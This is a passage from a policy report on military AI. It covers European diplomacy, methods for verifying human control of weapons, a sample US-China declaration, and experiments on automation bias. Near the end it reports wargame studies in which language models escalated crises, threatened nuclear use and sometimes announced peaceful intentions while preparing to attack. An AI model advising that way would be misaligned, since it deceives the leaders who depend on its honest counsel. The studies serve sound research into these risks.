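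The OSCE is the only one of these European bodies that includes both Russia and the United States, but it does not include China. Switzerland, which chaired it in 2026, held a conference on new technologies in Geneva in May. According to Bluewin's *Cassis urges OSCE to adopt a common approach to new technologies* (2026), the Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, told delegates that the greatest danger was political delay, though he did not want to regulate everything. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK statement to the Swiss OSCE Chairpersonship Conference* (2026), the British envoy supported dialogue and "practical mechanisms" but proposed no particular rule for weapons.

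A later conference in Zug discussed how to prevent cyber incidents from becoming military conflicts. According to Vindobona's *OSCE Conference in Zug Discusses De-escalation in Cyberspace* (2026), Cassis said there that AI can help people identify and analyse threats but cannot decide "when to communicate rather than retaliate". This is close to the principle Xi and Biden affirmed at Lima, applied to cyberattacks.

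The Swiss chairmanship initiated three joint statements at the OSCE ministers' meeting in Lugano on 3 and 4 December 2026, including one on what new technologies mean for security, according to UA.News' *В Лугано завершилась встреча Совета министров ОБСЕ* (2026) ("OSCE Ministerial Council meeting ends in Lugano"). Unlike a formal OSCE decision, a joint statement needs support only from the governments that choose to join it. The Straits Times' *OSCE meets in Switzerland with future clouded by Ukraine war deadlock* (2026) reported that neither the American nor the Russian foreign minister was due to attend.

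The OSCE can still reach some decisions under its consensus rule. In late November all 57 states, including Russia and the United States, agreed on a budget of 123 million euros for 2027. It was their second budget agreement of the year, after five years without one, according to Vindobona's *Agreement Reached Just Before the Summit* (2026). But the ministers left Lugano without agreeing on who would chair the organisation the following year. A rule on military AI would be much more contentious than a budget.

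### Hosting and drafting

Neutral hosts are useful when rivals want to talk but neither wants to visit the other. Sweden and Finland helped arrange the working groups at Stockholm, and American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. But Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026 without needing a European host.

Drafting is probably the more valuable service. A European government could write a short text that names decisions, such as ordering a cyberattack on a nuclear command network or a strike on another nuclear power's territory, and specifies what a person must do before each goes ahead. This would give Bessent's phrase "major military actions" a definition that both sides could accept or reject. The danger is that governments would arrange their operations to fall just outside the definition, as Russia appears to have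 done with its exercises.

A draft can also fail because its writers misjudge what the other side will accept. The Germans gave up on inspection two months before Akhromeyev accepted it. A sensible draft on military AI would therefore include some options that look too ambitious today, such as visits or exchanges of records, and let governments remove them later.

### Signing first

European states could also adopt a declaration among themselves, with commitments that others can check, and invite rivals to join. They might publish which decisions need human approval, let partners observe an exercise in which officers use AI, and promise to answer questions within a fixed time. These steps follow the pattern of notice, observation and clarification that worked for large military exercises. They would also reveal practical problems. For example, observers might learn too much about how fast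 a headquarters can react.

A good example might not persuade other states. Western governments named the divisions taking part in their military exercises for eleven years, and the Soviet Union still refused to do the same in 1986. European allies already trust each other, so a promise among them would do little by itself to reduce danger. It would mainly give them a tested procedure to offer when a rival became interested.

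The military drawbacks of a European declaration would depend on which decisions it covered. Keeping people in charge of a strike on a nuclear base would slow very few operations. Requiring a person to approve every drone strike could be dangerous for countries near Russia, because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator. Several of those countries have begun to leave the landmine treaty for similar reasons. A declaration that covered only rare, high-level decisions would be more likely to survive a crisis.

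### Britain and France as nuclear powers

Britain and France have more direct influence over nuclear weapons than any European organisation. Both take part in talks with the United States, Russia and China. There, they could propose the wording of the promise they made with the United States in 2022, as a broader alternative to the Lima sentence.

Britain and France could also explain how they carry out their own promise of human control, for example by publishing a rule that a person must check an AI-assisted warning against a separate source before it reaches the prime minister or president. Both countries keep at least one nuclear-armed submarine at sea, so their leaders would not have to launch within minutes to avoid losing the ability to retaliate. A slow human check is therefore fairly safe for them, but Russia or China might conclude for the same reason that they give up little by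 making the promise.

Britain and France would have to change their attitude to publish a rule, since both voted against the UN resolution that asked nuclear powers to do so. Russia might welcome their involvement, because it has long argued that limits on American weapons should take account of the British and French arsenals. It would probably raise that demand as soon as talks began, which could turn a discussion about human control into one about warhead numbers.

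### War in Ukraine, Russian terms and great-power deals

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the most serious obstacle to all these plans. European governments would be asking for a promise from a state that broke a much clearer one not to invade its neighbour. They would also be negotiating over drones and targeting software while helping Ukraine use both against Russian forces. A narrow agreement could still serve both sides if it reduced the risk of an accidental clash between Russia and NATO, but most European governments would reject any text that hindered Ukraine's defence.

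Russia says it wants to avoid such a clash. On 4 December, Russia and Belarus jointly called for steps to make incidents between armed forces in Europe less likely and complained that key military channels were "frozen", according to Anews' *Russia, Belarus call on West to address 'root causes'* (2026). They blamed NATO's forces and activity near their borders, and urged Western states to begin work immediately on the "root causes" of the crisis. If Moscow insists on settling these first, no small measure can go ahead. It may not insist, because the Soviet Union also arrived in Stockholm with sweeping demands and later dropped most of them. But that took a new leader who wanted better relations with the West, and Putin has shown no similar interest.

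The United States is not a dependable partner for European institutions either. At the OSCE's December 2025 meeting, it threatened to reconsider its participation unless the organisation made "genuine and immediate reforms", according to Vindobona's *OSCE Ministerial Council in Vienna* (2025). On AI, the United States has preferred to deal directly with China, which belongs to none of the European bodies that could draft a declaration.

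Kosaka found the same pattern in the 1980s. In 1985, while Reagan and Gorbachev were preparing for their first summit, American and Soviet diplomats agreed on the outline of the Stockholm document and barely consulted their allies. Western Europeans regained influence the next year because the superpowers had stopped making progress. Washington and Beijing may stall too if they try to write down what Bessent announced and cannot agree on a definition. A European draft could help them then, if someone has already written it and China has had a chance to comment.

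## Which parts of a declaration could be verified

If Washington and Beijing accepted a written definition of human control, their ability to check each other's compliance would depend on the clause. A government can easily tell whether its rival has published a rule or attended a meeting, but it has almost no way to tell whether an officer or a computer chose the target of an air strike.

### Why inspectors cannot see human control

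*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an earlier case in which inspectors had to distinguish weapons that looked the same from outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the similar-looking SS-25. The two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off.

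Autonomy gives off nothing that an inspector could measure in this way. Altmann (2024) explains in *Verification Is Possible* that the same drone can carry the same missile whether a distant operator or the onboard computer picks the target, and only the control software differs. Altmann, a German physicist who has worked on disarmament since 1985, thinks a ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns or attachment points for weapons under the wings. But around 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up soon.

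Inspectors could in principle read a drone's software, but Altmann expects armed forces to refuse this. Even if they agreed, the owner could upload a different version as soon as the inspectors left. He concludes that it is practically impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack by itself. Reading the software would also show inspectors which shapes and heat patterns it uses to identify targets, and therefore how to hide from it, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security is severe here.

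Even a complete copy of the software would leave out much of what makes human control real. Suppose a program displays a target and waits for an officer to press a button. She might have five minutes and a second source of intelligence, or ten seconds and forty more targets waiting. Her commander might praise her for refusing doubtful targets, or replace her. These conditions depend on procedure, staffing and training, which a military can change without changing the software. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) similarly argues that the military consequences of AI depend more on organisations than on the capabilities of any one model. An inspector could watch the officer for a day, but she would probably be more careful than usual while being watched.

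Governments have also not agreed on what an inspector should look for, because they still lack a shared definition of human control, according to *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) from SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. SIPRI's 2026 comparison of AI in the nuclear systems of China, India and the United States relied heavily on technical journals, media coverage and industry reports because official positions were unclear.

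A US government commission on AI concluded that arms control of AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable", but recommended looking for technical ways to make it verifiable. Altmann, who quotes the commission, warns that in the past, officials who opposed an arms control agreement sometimes claimed that nobody could verify it so that they didn't have to argue against it openly.

States also keep some promises that nobody verifies. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, note that governments regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. These examples are only mildly encouraging, because armies can fight well without either weapon and may find it much harder to give up drones that can attack without waiting for an operator.

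### Sealing the record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann propose that a state prove afterwards that a person ordered each attack its drones made, rather than try to prove that the drones cannot attack by themselves. Their five-step proposal is meant for a treaty banning autonomous weapons, with an international organisation to run the checks.

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands the operator gave and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records codes from physical keys that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record.
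2. A computer runs the record through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code. Changing a single bit of the file would change the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code.
3. A tamper-proof device at the control station stores the code and the time of the order to attack. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box", because outsiders know exactly how its hardware and software work.
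4. A second glass box on the drone notes when the weapon fires. Right after the attack, the control station sends its code and time to this box over the radio link, which leaves evidence that the station and the drone were in contact.
5. Inspectors collect the codes from time to time. Months later, they choose some attacks and ask the state for the full records. They run each record through the same hash function and check that the result matches the stored code.

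A record that shows an operator's order to fire at 14:03:07 and the drone firing at 14:03:09 is consistent with human control. If the drone had fired by itself and somebody had added an order afterwards, the order would have the later time.

Inspectors could choose attacks to examine either at random or because something looked suspicious. Altmann suggests two warning signs: a weapon that reacts faster than a person could, and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the available operators could control.

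The state reveals little until it hands over a record, since a spy who stole all the codes would have only meaningless strings of characters. Altmann would let states wait several months before handing one over, but probably not much more than a year, so that the details no longer help an enemy in the same fighting. The delay may not fully reassure a military, because year-old video could still show how well its sensors work at night.

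Inspectors could plausibly deter cheating by opening a modest number of records. Suppose that software secretly orders 1% of a state's attacks and that opening the record of such an attack always exposes it. If inspectors open 69 randomly chosen records, they have a 50% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.99^69). If they open six, the chance is about 6%, which was still enough to deter a patient government in the invented example of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

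This calculation doesn't hold if a state uses drones it never registered. Inspectors choose only from attacks by registered drones, so their chance of finding an attack by an unregistered one is zero, however many records they open. The weaker nuclear inspections that Baker describes had the same gap, because they focused on facilities that states had declared.

Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that national intelligence should reveal any prohibited activity large enough to be a serious strategic threat, because a militarily useful autonomous weapon needs extensive testing. This argument is more convincing for large combat aircraft than for small drones, which a state can test indoors or in a war it is already fighting.

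A matching code also proves only that nobody changed the record after the computer sealed it. The record could have been false from the start, for instance if the state staged the video. The state could cheat more simply by having a real operator approve every target the software proposes. The record would then be genuine even though the operator's control was almost worthless.

Gubrud and Altmann try to prevent this with a strict standard. A commander must have enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and must otherwise hold fire. The operator must make one unmistakable movement to select a target and another to attack it. This standard would rule out many of the uses militaries want decision-support systems for. Inspectors would still struggle to judge from a video whether a commander had thought about the information on the screen.

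The scheme would be especially hard to apply in a war like the one in Ukraine. When jamming cuts the radio link, a drone can't receive an order or exchange codes, so it would have to stop attacking. Loitering munitions destroy themselves and anything they have stored when they hit a target. Altmann suggests they send their information to the control station just before the attack, but says the rules for such weapons still need work. The scheme would exempt some automatic defences against incoming missiles, where a person would be too slow to respond.

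Both sides would have to trust that the glass boxes match their published design and that nobody has tampered with them. Most of the parts already exist, since armed forces routinely record remote-controlled attacks and hash functions are widely used. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with that of the drones. But in 2024, eleven years after the original proposal, his list of remaining work still included developing the boxes, testing them in simulations and systematically studying how states might cheat.

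States could try the scheme without a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the codes and confirm on request that a record is authentic. If China accused the United States over a particular strike, for example, the United States could release its record, and the intermediary could confirm that nobody had edited it since the day of the strike.

### Checking chips and programs

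Baker considers a different activity, training large AI models on thousands of specialised chips. Inspecting chips resembles inspecting nuclear material because both are physical objects that a state can declare and an inspector can count. States would declare where their large data centres are. Inspectors would check that the chips were there and unaltered, and mechanisms on the chips would show whether a training run had followed the agreed rules.

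Baker is cautiously optimistic because of the nuclear record. Almost all states have agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. By a rough calculation, inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear non-proliferation inspections, or less. But when Baker wrote in 2023, researchers still had to develop chip mechanisms that were secure, affordable and able to protect secrets.

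In one of Baker's examples of this approach, states might agree that large models used in autonomous weapons must go through certain training to reduce unintended behaviour. Inspectors could perhaps confirm that the training had taken place, but not whether the finished weapon waits for a person's approval. They might also miss a small model that runs on a drone, because it may never need a large data centre.

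Confidential computing, a feature of many modern server processors, could help verify the software itself. The processor runs a program in a protected area that is supposed to be unreadable even to the owner of the machine. It calculates a hash of the program and signs the result with a secret key. An outsider who checks the signature learns which program is running without seeing the data it handles. A military could use this to show that a targeting server runs a version of its software that a neutral laboratory has examined, and that this version asks for human approval and logs each answer.

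This proves something about one program on one machine, but the military could run a different program on another. The log would show that somebody approved a target, but not whether they had time to consider it. An outsider must also trust the company that made the processor. This is awkward between the United States and China, because many of these processors come from American companies and Beijing might suspect a hidden back door.

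The inspected party would also own the machine and could take it apart. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that a person with physical access to widely used server processors could extract their signing keys using equipment costing less than $1,000. A state with such a key could sign a false report. Inspectors therefore could not rely on confidential computing alone against a government determined to cheat, even though it is further along commercially than the glass boxes.

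Another approach is to examine the AI model directly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the calculations inside a model mean. Fujimoto and Benz judge that the field's methods can't yet produce conclusive evidence that AI experts in general would accept. Even a perfect method would explain only the model, not how an officer uses it.

| Method | What it could prove | Whom inspectors must trust | Readiness |
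|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed attack records | Nobody has edited the record of an attack, and the drone was in contact with its control station | Whoever builds and installs the glass boxes and holds the codes | Parts exist, but the full system still needed development and testing in 2024 |
| Inspection of AI chips | A large training run followed agreed rules | Inspectors' access and the security of the chips | Similar inspections exist for nuclear sites, but the chip mechanisms needed research in 2023 |
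| Confidential computing | A particular machine ran a particular program | The chip's manufacturer and whoever guards the machine | Available commercially, but vulnerable to physical attacks |
| Interpretability | How a model is likely to behave | The experts who interpret the results | Not yet reliable enough for an agreement |

### Measures that ask for less proof

Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney argued in 2020 that states can make their military AI easier to understand without proving anything about a particular attack. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the three proposed that leading AI countries use confidence-building measures to make their military AI research more transparent, and that governments start talking while their investments were still at an early stage.

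The workshop that Shoker and colleagues describe produced a more detailed list. It includes hotlines, sharing information about incidents, publishing "system cards" that describe what a model can do and how it fails, and marking AI-generated content. Participants also proposed sharing tests, running joint crisis exercises and working together to make systems fail. They had large general-purpose models in mind, not drones. Shoker and colleagues, citing a 2022 paper from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), note that AI is a general-purpose technology and not itself a weapon. The CCW talks therefore leave out many systems that could influence a war.

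A rule on autonomous weapons would not have covered the false intelligence report of spring 2026. A mark identifying AI-generated text might have warned the analysts, but only if the model that wrote the report added such marks and nobody removed them.

Shared test standards look more promising. Shoker and colleagues observe that research on making models safer is largely separate from research on making them more capable, so AI companies are often willing to publish safety tests. Perry World House adds that because much of this technology is commercial, some testing standards are already public, and an agreement can cite them more easily than it could cite a classified programme. For example, two militaries could agree to test how every targeting program behaves when its data are wrong. They would probably keep the results secret, because an enemy who learned that a drone mistakes buses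 for tanks in fog would know when to attack.

Perry World House also argues that people overstate the problem of AI changing too fast for diplomacy, because the relevant pace is that of military adoption, which takes years. This seems right for command procedures and large weapons, but it is less convincing for small drones in wartime, when a unit may install new software within days.

Outsiders could compare a state's published doctrine with its later conduct. The American directive on autonomous weapons already allows this to some extent, and a Chinese counterpart would make Beijing's promises much easier to discuss. But a government can stop paying attention to a text without withdrawing it. The Irregular Warfare Center says this appears to have happened to the 2023 American declaration on responsible military AI, which the Trump administration has not withdrawn.

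Governments could also give notice of exercises with large numbers of autonomous drones, as they do for missile launches. A rival that saw hundreds of drones taking off would then have less reason to fear an attack.

Marking autonomous vehicles could help at sea, where crews normally signal to each other. An uncrewed patrol boat could carry a special light or broadcast a radio code, so that a captain would know not to read its silence as hostility. Other ships could see whether a known autonomous boat displayed its mark, but not whether an unmarked boat had an operator on shore. A state at war would also have good reason to switch the marks off, since an enemy might use them to identify boats it could trick.

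*How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the European think tank cep, calls for "internationally verifiable commitment mechanisms" for military AI. The measures above are softer, but they are still worth having if the alternative is to wait years for a working glass box.

### What Sisson and Jiang propose

The most specific proposals for the United States and China come from an unofficial expert dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026 shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, presents an American view by Melanie Sisson and a Chinese view by Tianjiao Jiang. The Straits Times reported that the dialogue's work helps inform official discussions, but that neither government had publicly endorsed these proposals.

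Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Jiang also wants protections for critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. Under Sisson's rule, only humans could start AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.

The two rules sound similar, but the same attack could break one and not the other. Suppose an American officer orders an AI agent to explore a Chinese power company's network, and the agent finds a route into a nuclear command system and disables part of it. This appears to cross Jiang's red line, because the agent attacked the system autonomously. Under Sisson's rule, American lawyers could argue that the officer had started the operation, so the rule was not broken. A joint text would need to require a human to approve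 the particular target.

The shared definition of "meaningful human control" that Jiang calls for would help to prevent such arguments. American and Chinese experts in the dialogue had already prepared parallel lists of terms, as Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains. The lists help each side understand what the other means, but they don't commit both sides to the same definitions. Agreeing on terms is difficult even within one country. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* calls for a common vocabulary for the US military, its allies and the companies that supply them.

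A shared definition could turn an argument about whether human control was "meaningful" into questions of fact, though it would not make that control visible. For example, if the declaration required each target to be confirmed by a named officer with authority to refuse, a sealed record could show whether that had happened.

### One declaration in five clauses

An imaginary US-Chinese declaration shows how much easier some promises are to check than others.

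1. Only a human may order the use of nuclear weapons.
2. No AI system may attack the other side's nuclear command systems unless a human has approved that target.
3. Each side will publish its rules for reviewing weapons that use AI.
4. Each side will tell the other within 24 hours about a serious incident involving its military AI.
5. Military and technical experts from both sides will meet every year.

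Outsiders could look for evidence on the nuclear clause in laws, doctrine, intercepted communications and defectors' accounts. None of this would prove that there is no hidden automatic mode. A record of the decision could be sealed like any other, but after a nuclear attack there might be nobody left to open it. A state could practise its procedures in front of foreign observers, but they would learn who can order a launch, how officers check that the order is genuine and how long this takes. That information would help an enemy planning to destroy the leadership first.

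A government could also make the clause meaningless without building an automatic launcher, by keeping the president in charge but having software filter every warning he sees. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that the Lima statement has the same gap. Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, reads the same statement in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* as a sign of growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in the "authorization or execution" of a launch. His reading shows that even a well-informed reader can take the promise to cover more than it says. The Irregular Warfare Center says that people now have less time to verify an alert than at any point since the Cold War.

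The clause on cyberattacks covers acts that leave more evidence, since the victim may find traces in its network. But those traces may look the same whether a human or an AI agent chose the target. Very fast movement through the network would suggest an agent, though a human could have approved the target beforehand. The easiest way to cheat is to let the agent choose the target and have a human write the approval afterwards. An investigation would expose the attacker's hacking tools and the victim's weaknesses, so both sides might prefer to keep quiet.

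This clause also gives an attacker a difficult choice once the victim has found the intrusion. If the attacker says that no human approved the target, it admits breaking its promise. If it says that a human did, it can claim to have kept its promise, but it admits deliberately attacking a nuclear command system, which is far more alarming. Many governments would deny that a human approved the target, even if one had.

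A ban on all attacks against nuclear command systems would be easier to check, because the victim would not have to work out who or what had chosen the target. It would also be a larger concession, since both militaries may want to keep the option of such attacks in a war. The two sides would have to distinguish attacks from spying, much as the 2015 cyber pledge tried to distinguish commercial theft from ordinary espionage. American and Chinese experts have at least shown that they can discuss the subject without secret material. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021) compiles unclassified knowledge about cyber threats to nuclear command for both countries to use.

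Anyone can see whether a government has published its review rules. The government chooses what to include, so it risks few secrets. Washington could comply immediately by pointing to its existing directive. A government could cheat through the exceptions to its rules, by granting secret waivers or describing a new autonomous weapon as a minor upgrade to an old one. Publishing the number of reviews and waivers each year would make this somewhat harder, though a rival could not check the numbers.

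Each side could partly verify the incident clause, because it will notice some incidents itself. If a Chinese drone strayed over an American ship and no message followed within 24 hours, Washington would know that Beijing had missed the deadline. It would probably never hear about a drone that attacked the wrong target on a Chinese test range. The easiest excuse for silence is that the incident was not serious or that AI did not cause it. Each side would also worry that an honest notice would reveal how its system fails.

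The deadline could be a problem for Beijing. Carla Freeman says that China's rigid hierarchy discourages junior officers from taking the initiative with American counterparts, and she estimates that a response would take days, which is longer than the clause allows. The text could ask for two messages. The first would give only the time and place of the event and whether it was intentional, and a fuller explanation could follow a week later. An officer could send the first message more easily if senior leaders had approved a standard form in advance.

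Attendance at the annual meeting is the easiest part of the declaration to verify. It is also the easiest to make worthless, because a government could send diplomats who know nothing about command systems and have them read prepared statements. A government could also cancel in protest over an unrelated issue, as Beijing has done with military talks. Even a government acting in good faith may find it difficult to choose the right people. The Straits Times reports that China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, while in Washington the subject is spread across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.

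| Clause | Observable evidence | Easiest way to cheat | Secret at risk | How easy to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human orders nuclear use | Laws, doctrine, intelligence reports | Keep a hidden automatic mode, or let software decide what the leader sees | How a launch order works and how long it takes | Almost impossible |
| No autonomous attack on nuclear command | Traces in the victim's network | Let an agent choose the target and invent an approval later | Hacking tools and network weaknesses | Very hard |
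| Published review rules | The published text | Grant secret waivers | Little, since the state edits the text | Easy for publication, hard for practice |
| Incident notice within 24 hours | A message, or silence after an incident the rival saw | Call the incident minor or blame something else | How a system fails | Fairly easy for visible incidents |
| Annual expert meeting | Dates and names of participants | Send people who know nothing | Little | Easy |

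The most important clauses are the hardest to check, and the same is probably true of other declarations. The first two matter most because a mistake in a nuclear command system could start a nuclear war, and states hide those systems more carefully than almost anything else for the same reason. The last three concern things that one government deliberately shows another, so they are easy to see but also easy to stage.

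The clauses that are easier to verify could still produce some evidence about the harder ones. An officer who runs a real approval procedure can answer detailed questions at an annual meeting about who replaces a sick colleague or what happens when two reviewers disagree. A government that had made up the procedure would need to prepare a consistent story and repeat it every year. These conversations might reveal a government that had signed the declaration and done nothing about it, though they would not expose one determined to lie.

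Baker recommends starting with a limited system that states can expand quickly when they are willing. Nuclear inspections expanded this way after Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspectors, and the Stockholm inspections followed a decade of voluntary notices. A declaration could likewise start with the last three clauses and add sealed records for a few types of drone once engineers had tested the glass boxes. Those records would help most with conventional strikes, which none of the five clauses covers.

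Officials might report that a rival had kept four of the five clauses when they knew nothing about the two that mattered most. A government could guard against this by reporting on each clause separately. In most years, it could honestly report only that it knew of no violation of the nuclear clause and could not confirm compliance.

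## What experiments and incidents show about human control and escalation

Even if the United States and China kept a promise of human control, war would become less likely only if people made better decisions than the software would have made alone. In experiments, people catch some of a machine's mistakes and adopt others. How many they catch seems to depend on their skill at the task, their knowledge of AI and what they can check for themselves.

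### How people respond to advice from a machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on software more than its accuracy justifies, while *algorithm aversion* is the tendency to ignore software that deserves more trust. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both among 9,000 adults in the United States, China, Russia, France, Britain, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea. The samples represented each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

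Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had five practice rounds, in which they learned whether each answer was right, and then ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. They gave an answer, saw a recommendation and could then change their minds. Some read that the recommendation came from an AI algorithm, and others read that it came from a human analyst. They also read that the adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. Horowitz and Kahn gave no recommendation in some rounds, and in the others they chose at random whether it was correct.

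Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of a change was highest among those who knew a little about AI.

| Background in AI | Chance of switching at the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
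| Experience (programming, using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with no background in AI are wary of it, people with some background trust it too readily, and people with the most background know when to question it. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. An officer who has taken a short course on AI might therefore defer to it more than one who has taken none. But the study compared different people at one moment and didn't follow anyone through a course.

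These figures measure how often people changed their minds, not how often they made a mistake. Someone whose first answer is wrong should change it if the advice is right. The average participant got only 53% of the practice rounds right, compared with 50% for guessing, so many had good reason to listen to anyone who claimed to know better. They could not have known that the advice was about as likely to be wrong as right.

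### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians. The paper's tables give 14% and 23%, while its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%, but the ratio is similar. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. By the figures in the text, they switched in 8.5% of rounds when they read that it had been tested extensively and in 4.6% when it had not. The civilians switched about equally often in both cases.

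In the easier rounds of Kahn and colleagues' experiment, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. Only about half of the advice was wrong, so civilians who received wrong advice followed it perhaps 18% of the time.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI taught the cadets when to trust a machine, although they acknowledge that their study cannot prove it. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians, and Horowitz and Kahn had already found that people who did well in practice were less likely to change their answers. The civilians also took the test three years before the cadets, when most people had not yet used a chatbot. The cadets were students earning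 a little course credit, so the study is only indirect evidence of how a tired officer would behave in a war.

### What the word "involved" leaves out

Bessent said that a human should be "involved" in military decisions. Every participant in these experiments was involved, but the protection they offered varied widely.

Suppose that software mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy one. The test has only two possible answers, so a reviewer who is right 52% of the time would make the same mistake in 48% of cases before seeing the software's advice. A reviewer with the cadets' practice score would make it in 23% of cases. These figures assume that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. One blurred image may mislead both, and the reviewer would then catch even fewer of the software's mistakes.

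In the harder rounds, one of the three features that distinguish the aircraft was completely hidden, so even a careful participant could not always tell whether the advice was right. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in these rounds. An officer who sees only a recommendation and a confidence score also cannot always tell whether the recommendation is right.

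More reliable software may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. After approving 500 correct recommendations, a reviewer has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

Each person's workload also matters. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using the Maven targeting system needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Many of the 2,000 presumably did routine work, but some of them might have noticed a mistake. Either team would satisfy a rule that somebody must be involved.

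Giving people the power to overrule a machine doesn't guarantee they will use it well. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. In 2003 Patriot missile batteries misidentified friendly aircraft in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame the opposite failure, an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings.

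### What language models do in simulated crises

The aircraft test involved a narrow question with a right answer. A leader in a crisis might instead ask a language model what to do next, and researchers have used simulated crises to see what these models recommend.

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models each play eight invented countries. They scored every action by how far it escalated the conflict, with nuclear attack scoring highest. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional US-Chinese crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) says they found that the models were significantly more aggressive than the humans and very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario. But Lamparth and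 colleagues also found considerable overall agreement between the models and the experts.

The models in both studies are now old. Payne, a specialist in strategy at King's College London, used three newer ones: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

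No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. At most, the models reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. According to Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026), the models almost always threatened to use nuclear weapons. Strategic nuclear attacks, the largest kind, were rare in Payne's games but did occur. The difference between threatening and attacking matters because a leader who follows a model's advice to threaten can still decide not to launch, although the threat may frighten the other side into acting first.

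Deadlines changed the results. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. Payne describes a model that seemed passive in open-ended scenarios but would use strategic nuclear weapons to avoid losing at a deadline. A military that had tested this model only in exercises without deadlines could wrongly expect cautious advice in a crisis. Each model played only a handful of games, so the size of the change is uncertain.

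Payne also built accidents into the games. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that model, so its opponent saw just the action. Governments have hotlines for such accidents, but a hotline message helps only if the recipient believes it, and Payne's models sometimes announced peaceful intentions while preparing to attack. If officials used such models to draft crisis messages, they would need to check those messages as carefully as the models' military advice.

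These games are a good reason not to let a language model decide alone. They are weaker evidence that a human would decide better, because Payne had no human players to compare with the models. His scenarios also involved two hostile powers, and every game ended with a declared winner, which may have encouraged the models to fight. A model playing a leader suffers no consequences and may partly be imitating the many books and films about nuclear crises in its training data. A military would probably also give a model different instructions.

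War on the Rocks concludes that software offering options to a leader may bias the choice towards escalation, and notes that China's DeepSeek is among the models that lean towards nuclear options in simulations. Payne tested models without human decision-makers, and Horowitz and Kahn did not test their human decision-makers in a crisis, so neither study shows how a president in a crisis would respond to a list of options from a model that favours escalation. The model would probably have less influence if the president also considered options from human advisers who had not seen its list.

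### Would anyone believe the pledge?

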